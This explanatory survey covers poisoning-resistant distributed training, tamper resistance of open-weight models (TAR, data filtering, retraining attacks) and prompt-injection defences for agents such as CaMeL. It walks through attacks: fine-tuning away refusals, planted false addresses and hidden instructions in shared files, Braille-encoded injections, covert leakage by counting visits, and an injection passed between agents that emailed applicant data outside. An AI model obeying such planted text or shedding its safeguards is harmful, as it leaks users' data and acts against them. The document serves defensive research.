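The verifiers and the workers that run the first and last layers must be honest. Verifiers are fairly cheap because they don't need graphics cards. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each costs $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker, and expect the training organiser to pay for the verifiers.

More than half the workers in every stage must also be honest, which is harder to arrange than an honest majority overall. The tests placed two malicious workers in each stage. If 32 malicious workers were instead scattered at random among 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage had four or more, and so lacked an honest majority, would be over 80%. Larger stages make this much less likely. A formula in the paper gives a 99% probability that every stage would have an honest majority with 100 workers in each of 16 stages, even if up to 492 of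 the 1,600 were malicious.

SENTINEL checks only what passes between stages. Workers in the same stage hold copies of the same layers and average their updates, and an attacker can still corrupt that average. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest using Krum or a similar rule for this step, and found that adding one did little harm to training. They treat backdoors as out of scope.

### Forty days of people coming and going

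From 14 May to 23 June 2026, Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, ran a public project to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 outside computers took part, at most about 60 at a time. Most had consumer graphics cards. The computers joined 669 times and left 607 times in total.

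The system, Agora, is designed to keep training when workers leave. Coordinating programs called *trainers* send each piece of work to whichever workers are available and skip any that have stopped responding. Workers in the same stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, leaving out any worker that is late. A new worker usually starts with an outdated copy of its layers, so it only receives averages for 400 steps, then does trial runs on real data for another 100 without affecting other workers. A worker that fails two out of three rounds of averaging shuts itself down.

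When many computers left Agora at once around step 40,000, the loss was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. The loss stayed slightly above that of a data-centre reference run, which covered only the first 27,000 steps. For the same theoretical computing power, Agora processed about 63% as many tokens as a comparable data-centre system. In separate experiments on a model with about a billion parameters, the team deliberately made workers fail. Training slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the averaging, then sped up again after the faulty workers had gone.

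A worker that drops out is much easier to handle than one that sends false values. If the fifth worker in the first example had dropped out instead of sending −100, the mean of the remaining four would have been 1.0. The experiments with failing workers therefore don't show how many malicious workers Agora could tolerate, and Avraham and colleagues report no tests with malicious workers.

Agora protects against malice mostly by controlling who can join and what they can access. Newcomers must identify themselves and pass a check that they are running unmodified software. They then receive a short-lived digital pass, which Pluralis can decline to renew. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, kept four of its own computers in each of the other stages, and let only its own computers calculate the averages.

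A computer that averages correctly can still produce a bad result if a worker sends it bad values. Agora uses a mean weighted by the number of training samples each worker reports having processed. In a stage of 16 equally weighted workers, if 15 send 1.0 for some parameter and one sends −100, the mean is −5.3. The software check is supposed to prevent this, but it has to verify a program running on a machine that the attacker owns. The rule that makes a faulty worker shut itself down has the same weakness, because it is part of that program.

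The Agora report doesn't mention using SENTINEL. The trainers already relay everything that passes between stages, so they would be a natural place to put SENTINEL's checks. Those checks still wouldn't protect the averaging within each stage.

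## Open-weight models built to withstand retraining by attackers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it. Attackers have every parameter and work on private computers, so they don't have to evade monitoring. In the usual threat model, they want dangerous knowledge or help with harmful requests, and they want the model's other abilities to stay intact. Their computing power is limited, because someone who could train a comparable model from scratch wouldn't need the released one.

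### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts a chatbot can screen its messages, close abusive accounts and replace the model quickly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why these safeguards don't work for a model whose weights have been released. A developer can publish a content filter with the weights, but users can switch it off. Nobody can see what users do with their own copies or recall those copies.

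In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A released copy therefore can't recover in the sense that resilience requires. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Any protection has to be in the parameters at release and has to hold against attacks invented later.

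### Why refusals come off so easily

During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. By then the model has already learned most of what it knows, and this training changes how it uses that knowledge without removing it.

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 hazardous facts, and refusal training adds a single switch that stops it from stating any of them. An attacker who trains the model to state ten of the facts flips the switch, and the model will then state the other 990 too. If the model had never learned the facts, the same training would teach it only those ten, and the attacker would have to find the rest elsewhere. Real networks have no single switch, and facts overlap, so the difference is less clear-cut in practice.

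A model's refusals can break down after a handful of training steps. People can weaken them unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on harmless material for their own work. According to Casper and colleagues, people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

*Unlearning* methods go further than refusals and try to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining, but most have also failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Two designs try to improve on this. One is still applied after pretraining but trains the model against simulated tampering, and the other prevents the model from learning the material during pretraining.

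### TAR, which rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. Like the adversarial training of image classifiers, it puts an attacker inside the training loop, but this attacker changes the parameters instead of the input:

1. Add an ordinary safeguard to a finished model. For hazardous knowledge, this means training the model until hazardous text produces random-looking internal signals.
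2. Make a copy and fine-tune it as an attacker would, for 64 steps. These are the inner steps.
3. Measure how badly the safeguard has suffered in the copy, and calculate the gradient of that loss.
4. Do the same for other simulated attacks and average the gradients.
5. Calculate another gradient on harmless text, to preserve the model's general ability.
6. Update the original model with both gradients and throw the copies away. This is one outer step. For hazardous knowledge, the training took 750 of them.

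The objective is

min over θ of [ λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the released parameters and attack(θ) for the parameters after a simulated attack. L_TR is small when the safeguard survives the attack. L_retain is the usual next-token loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for internal signals that drift from those of the model before step 2. The two λs are the weights on these losses. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave tamper resistance a weight of 4 and general ability a weight of 1.

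Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a change in θ alters all 64 inner steps, which takes too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose a parameter is at 2.0 and a simulated attack moves it to 1.4. If the safeguard would work better in the attacked copy with the parameter at 1.5, TAR moves the original towards 2.1, assuming the same attack would again subtract 0.6.

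The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's own loss, it shot up during the first few inner steps, and then the simulated attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge they instead maximised *entropy*, so that the attacked copy would spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually thwarted the simulated attacker throughout the 64 steps.

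TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

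| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The attacks recovered nearly everything that RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get round the safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

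### Running the same attack five times

In the first version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked this claim on their released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could reverse the result.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original attacks on the biology model, using the original code but shuffling the training data differently for each run. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that one reached about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The published figures were within the range they saw, but the best run of every attack got above 60%, not far below the accuracy of the model without a safeguard. An attacker can also run an attack five times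 and keep the best result, so the average is a poor measure of security.

Switching to a widely used training program or modestly changing the training settings made the attacks more reliable. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so an attacker who keeps those steps stable can retrain the model much more easily.

One failure required no tampering. The first released model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its whole answer. A second release fixed this but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that second model on biology text it wasn't meant to forget also brought back much of the suppressed knowledge. This harmless text couldn't have taught the model the hazardous material,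 so the model must have retained it.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems in another defence, RepNoise, but they mainly criticise how researchers state their claims. They cite the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues have partly accepted this. In their revised paper, they thank several members of Qi's team for discussions and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands. They acknowledge that TAR's robustness varies when attackers fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, or use some learning rates that the simulated attacks didn't cover. They maintain that developers can patch such weaknesses one by one, which may be true, but developers can only do this before they release a model.

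### Deep Ignorance, which leaves the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data before pretraining began. Hazardous biology has a recognisable vocabulary, which gives a filter something to search for. Theirs has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training set. About 92% of documents pass this way.
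2. A small language model, trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text, scores the remaining documents. Those that score above a threshold are left out.

The search is so fast and the second model so small that filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. Their "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The "weak" filter used both stages in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Both filters removed a lot of harmless biology text, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

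Testing whether a model lacks knowledge is hard because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without it. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test hid the options from the model. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing in the second test. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

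The main attack fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted it throughout. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the durability of the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals for harmful material.

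O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it took a lot of compute, was hard to run reliably, and had done poorly in other researchers' tests. Their own models were also fairly weak for their size and had not been post-trained as chatbots.

They also tried to make the filtered models more resistant by training them on documents with false information about biological threats. This slowed the attacks slightly at best, and it often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught the models how the subject is usually discussed.

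Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Researchers who removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse. A model can learn rudeness or a tendency to comply with requests from almost any text, while a technical fact may appear in only a few documents.

It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but think finding good training data may be harder. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and those are deliberately harmless. But nobody has measured how much data a real attacker would need, or how much expertise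 in preparing it.

### When the user supplies the missing text

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use text it is given. If a user pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine, the model can use that text as it would any other.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking interferes with the processing of such text wherever it comes from. But an attacker can remove that protection by fine-tuning, and no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

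A model's ability to use papers supplied to it may matter less than it seems to, since someone who already has the right paper can read it without help. It is harder to say whether a model that lacks the background knowledge can find the right papers and combine them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so missing knowledge might still limit a model. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and they list protection against supplied information as an unsolved problem.

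The same limitation can be useful for a hosted model, because a company could keep the hazardous material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts.

### What the 2026 tests favour

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusal safeguards much harder than most of the safeguards' designers had. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the best settings for each combination of model and attack, usually with 40 attempts. They counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. They scored harmfulness from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

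Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, the largest improvement among the five defended versions of that model. But it cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% even before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

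The defences did better against weak attacks. With at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster failed against the full attack, but such a defence could still prevent accidents when people fine-tune a model for honest purposes.

*TamperTest*, another 2026 benchmark, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could reveal a safeguard that holds for a while and then collapses. It too found failures in existing defences.

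TAR's basic idea is still in use. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack, records how far it moved the parameters, and reuses that shift for several defensive updates, making long simulated attacks practical. The paper reports that PATCHER works across various model sizes and attacks. However, TamperBench doesn't include PATCHER among its defences, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for independent tests.

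TamperBench covers only refusals, so it doesn't directly test filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have not confirmed that any method applied after pretraining withstands more than several hundred steps of retraining. They consider filtering more promising. O'Brien and Casper led the Deep Ignorance study, so this judgment is not independent, but they also report failures, including an attempt to filter data for gpt-oss that had little effect. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within it.

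In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) offer more support for acting early. They filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to train on to bring the model's loss on such text down to that of an unfiltered model.

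| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression made the attacker's job take 20 times longer and barely affected the model's loss on other text, although it did some harm to the model's grasp of biology, the most closely related subject. The advantage grew with model size, while applying RMU after pretraining hardly helped at any size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, and the largest model is small by current standards.

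Filtering alone looks far weaker here, at 100,000 tokens of retraining, than in Deep Ignorance, at 300 million. But the test here was predicting medical text, while Deep Ignorance tested answers to expert questions. A model can probably get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, well before it can answer expert questions.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) poses the most serious challenge to filtering. Different sets of parameters can give the same network identical outputs for every input, yet further training can be much faster from one set than from another. An attacker can convert one set into another with little computation before training begins. A model that seems slow to learn hazardous material may therefore be slow only with the particular parameters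 its developer released.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the Deep Ignorance models with a short attack of 293 steps, repeated three times. The strongly filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used for the attack, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. The filtered model reached 69.3% after it was rewritten in an equivalent form. Rewriting the unfiltered model in a different way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text.

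They conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering may be little more than an accident of form. Their figures leave some doubt, because some of the gap remained on questions that weren't part of the attack. The rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% on these and the unfiltered one 60.0%, though three runs are too few to be sure of the gap's size. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

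The paper also proves that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, by constructing a model that contains no information about a task and learns it perfectly in one step. Rosati and colleagues still consider filtering useful. TAR lost most of its claimed durability in outside tests and reduces general ability much more than filtering does, so the evidence favours filtering, preferably with suppression during pretraining. But nobody has yet compared these designs against attackers who can rewrite each model into whatever form is easiest to retrain.

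## Agents that keep untrusted text from issuing instructions

An attacker who can't change a language model's parameters may still be able to write text that the model will read. This is most dangerous when the model is part of an *agent*, a program that lets the model act through tools such as a file store, a mailbox or a payment service. The model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is finished.

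Suppose Alice has an agent that can read her files and send email. She asks it to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's title and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. Other people can edit the notes, and one of them has put in a false address for Bob.

The developer controls the model, the tools and the software that connects them, but not the emails, web pages and shared files that the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes what an attacker might want from an email assistant, such as leaking private information, sending messages in the user's name or hiding an important email. An attacker can attempt these without access to the user's account by planting instructions in something the agent will open.

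### One stream of text

When the agent opens the notes, the model receives the developer's instructions, Alice's request and the notes as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give more authority to a user's words than to a file's. But the markers are only more tokens, and the model learns the preference from examples, so the preference can fail on text unlike those examples.

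Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives both in the same input, and Willison knows of no reliable way to make it follow instructions in one kind of text while treating another only as data.

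### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers have nevertheless made models much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models, each by placing text in one email, file or web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

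The contestants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

A success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so a test has to measure success over a set number of attempts. The table shows results for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's February 2026 system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. The other figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

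| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

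The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true attack success rate of about 2%. A review of a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance has improved again.

Willison argues that even a defence that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Adaptive attacks in 2025 defeated many published filters and protective prompts, raising attack success rates from near zero to above 90%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Some designers therefore assume that text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what can happen when it does.

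### One model plans and another reads

The oldest principle these agents use is *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A simple version is to choose the tools for a task before reading any untrusted text, then switch off the rest. Alice's agent only needs to read files and send one email, so an instruction hidden in the notes could not make it delete anything. The instruction could still make the agent email the document to a stranger, because the task requires sending email.

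In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools. Only the *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. When the quarantined model finds Bob's address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as "address". The privileged model can then call a tool to send the document to "address" without seeing the actual address. If the notes also contain an instruction to forward Alice's other files, the only model that reads it cannot send anything.

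The quarantined model still extracts the false address from the notes, the software puts it into the email, and the document goes to the attacker. Alice asked for every step, and only the address was wrong. This happens whether the notes contained an instruction to return that address or simply listed it as Bob's.

### How CaMeL stops the false address

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), using the example of Bob's document. Their remedy is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It adds *provenance tracking*, a record of where each value came from that the system checks when it is about to use the value:

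1. The privileged model reads Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires understanding some text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. The answer has to fit a set format, such as an email address.
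4. The interpreter labels every value with its *sources*, meaning where it came from, and its *readers*, meaning who may see it. A value derived from others keeps a record of them.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs that tool's *policy*, a short function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

For Alice's request, a simplified program might be:

```
notes    = find_file("notes of last meeting with Bob")
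title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the policy for sending email requires that Alice named the recipient herself or already has them in her contacts, and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment.

| Value or action | Where it came from | What the interpreter does |
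|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that others can edit | Allows the reading and labels the text untrusted |
| title | The notes | Labels it untrusted |
| address | The notes | Labels it untrusted |
| document | Alice's files, chosen by a title from the notes | Allows the reading and records who may see the file |
| Sending the email | Uses the address and the document | Stops, because the address came from the notes and isn't in Alice's contacts |

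The interpreter then refuses to send the email or asks Alice to approve it. It would do the same if the notes contained Bob's real address and Alice had never saved it, because it does not check whether the address is correct.

An attacker could instead leave the address alone and change the title to that of a payroll file. The policy stops the email if the file's readers label doesn't include Bob. If the label does include him, he gets the wrong document without any rule being broken.

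This approach assesses an action by what influenced it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that harmless-looking content can still lead to unsafe behaviour if it influences the wrong action. An email address looks the same whether a user typed it or a stranger planted it, so a filter that reads only the address has little basis for telling the two cases apart.

### Results on AgentDojo

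*AgentDojo* is a widely used set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four areas (office work, Slack messages, banking and travel) and 35 attacker goals. It pairs each task with each goal in the same area, which gives 949 tests. In each test, the attacker's text appears in something the agent reads.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences using GPT-4o as the model. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so its row contains the figures its designers published.

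| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Switching off unneeded tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, its agent completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack, it did slightly better than the undefended agent because the injections often diverted that agent from its work.

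CaMeL loses some tasks because its privileged model has to plan everything in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can read a file and then decide what to do next. The privileged model even needs to know the format of each tool's results before seeing any. CaMeL loses other tasks because its policies block them. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the 97 tasks without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and blocked at least 17. A better planner might complete many of the failed tasks, but not those that a policy forbids.

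CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents work together. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These losses came from having to plan ahead, because the policies were turned off, and they would be larger in a working system with the policies on.

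CaMeL also takes more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that the median task needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, but the medians in their table imply about 1.8 and 2.2 times. The table's averages are higher, at 3.6 and 6.1 times, because some tasks use very large amounts. In a test of 200 AgentDojo cases with a different model, *ToolFence* (2026) found that an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds per task and CaMeL took 81.7, mainly because CaMeL called the model repeatedly to write its programs.

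A 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo doesn't show that a defence will withstand stronger attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0%, with 74.1% of tasks completed, by having a second language model rewrite each tool's results to remove suspicious text. They then broke their own defence with stronger attacks. In one, they wrote the injection in Braille, and the second model translated it into plain English and passed it to the agent.

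The better argument for CaMeL is that clever wording doesn't help an injection, because the interpreter applies the same rule to the false address however the notes present it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* tested another defence that checks actions outside the model, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time in a small trial. The paper leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work.

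### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL prevents text in the notes from adding steps to the program, but the text can still be false. If Alice asks for a summary and someone has falsely written in the notes that the budget was approved, the summary will probably repeat it. No policy stops this, because Alice asked for a summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a document with a hidden line telling the reader to forward it to an outside address. An agent that repeats the line in a summary doesn't forward the document itself, but the person reading the summary might follow the instruction.

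CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If Alice copies a paragraph from a website into her request, any instruction in that paragraph goes straight to the privileged model.

Information can leak without appearing in any labelled value. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number. Each visit is harmless on its own, but the owner of the page can learn the number by counting the visits.

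According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a guarantee of this kind holds only for what the tracking covers, and it rarely covers everything. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a gap that the paper found in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, "urgent" keeps its original label, even though its value depended on the notes. A policy that relied on the label would then trust a value that whoever edits the notes can control. A corrected interpreter could close this gap, but false statements in a summary would remain.

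### Simpler designs

Many agents do only a few things and don't need a custom interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern, with labels and policies added.

| Pattern | How it works | What someone who edits the notes can still do |
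|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the agent can't look up Bob's address |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading the notes | Change the address or the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get one file wrongly included or left out |
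| Dual LLM | The privileged and quarantined models described above | Change the address or the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program before reading the notes | Change the address or the text, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once it has served its purpose | The pattern is for attacks in the request, so it doesn't address the notes |

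Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices among hundreds of files. An attacker can use a malicious file to make the agent count that file as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice, but they can't use it to affect how the agent treats the other files or to make the agent email them to a stranger.

An action selector suits a customer service chatbot that only needs to link to an order or a settings page. But its designers have to anticipate every useful action, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

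Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building more limited agents. They compare training models to resist injections with making image classifiers withstand adversarial examples, a problem still unsolved after more than a decade. However, training leaves the agent free to change its plan. It also covers cases that the patterns miss, since a well-trained model may detect an instruction hidden in a document and leave it out of the summary. The two approaches can be combined, because CaMeL can use models trained to resist injections.

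### Writing policies and approving actions

Someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool that can do harm. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 such tools in the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller warn of duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. *SPA* (2026) notes that systems with detailed rules for each tool are only as secure as those rules are correct and complete.

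Strict policies also interrupt people. If Alice often writes to new addresses, her agent will often ask for permission, and she may start approving requests without reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through. He also mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

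Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user for approval less often. Their agent would read public information after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own workspace, and require stronger approval for emails and payments. Alice would still have to approve the email to Bob, and she could easily miss a false address that resembles the real one.

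Approval works best when a person can see everything that matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking a draft email is fairly easy on a computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user could miss private information encoded in invisible characters. They suggest that tracking data explicitly, as CaMeL does, may help people decide better. For example, a warning that Bob's address came from a file edited by someone else would give Alice more information than a request to confirm the email.

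### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a program may do a lot of work before CaMeL stops it. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it. It builds a map of every path the program could take, then uses a *model checker*, a tool that searches such maps for paths that break a rule.

In Alice's case, the program sends an email to an address taken from the notes. That breaks the rule whatever the notes contain, so CaMeLoT can reject the program before opening the notes. It then gives the privileged model the path that broke the rule and prompts it to write a new program, which might look up Bob's address in Alice's contacts instead.

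The method can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a manager's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. It can't check facts that are known only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. It fully covered 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies and relied on CaMeL for the rest.

ToolFence reduces overhead in another way. It drafts a blueprint of the expected actions and uses a language model to review only the actions that don't match it. Its average time per task was 10.3 seconds, about an eighth of CaMeL's in the same test.

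### When agents pass messages to each other

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents. Suppose one of Alice's agents reads files, another sends email, and a third coordinates them. The coordinator gets notes from the file agent and writes to the email agent, "Send Bob this summary", followed by text from the notes. The email agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the untrusted text, including any instruction hidden there.

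Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The messaging agent then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

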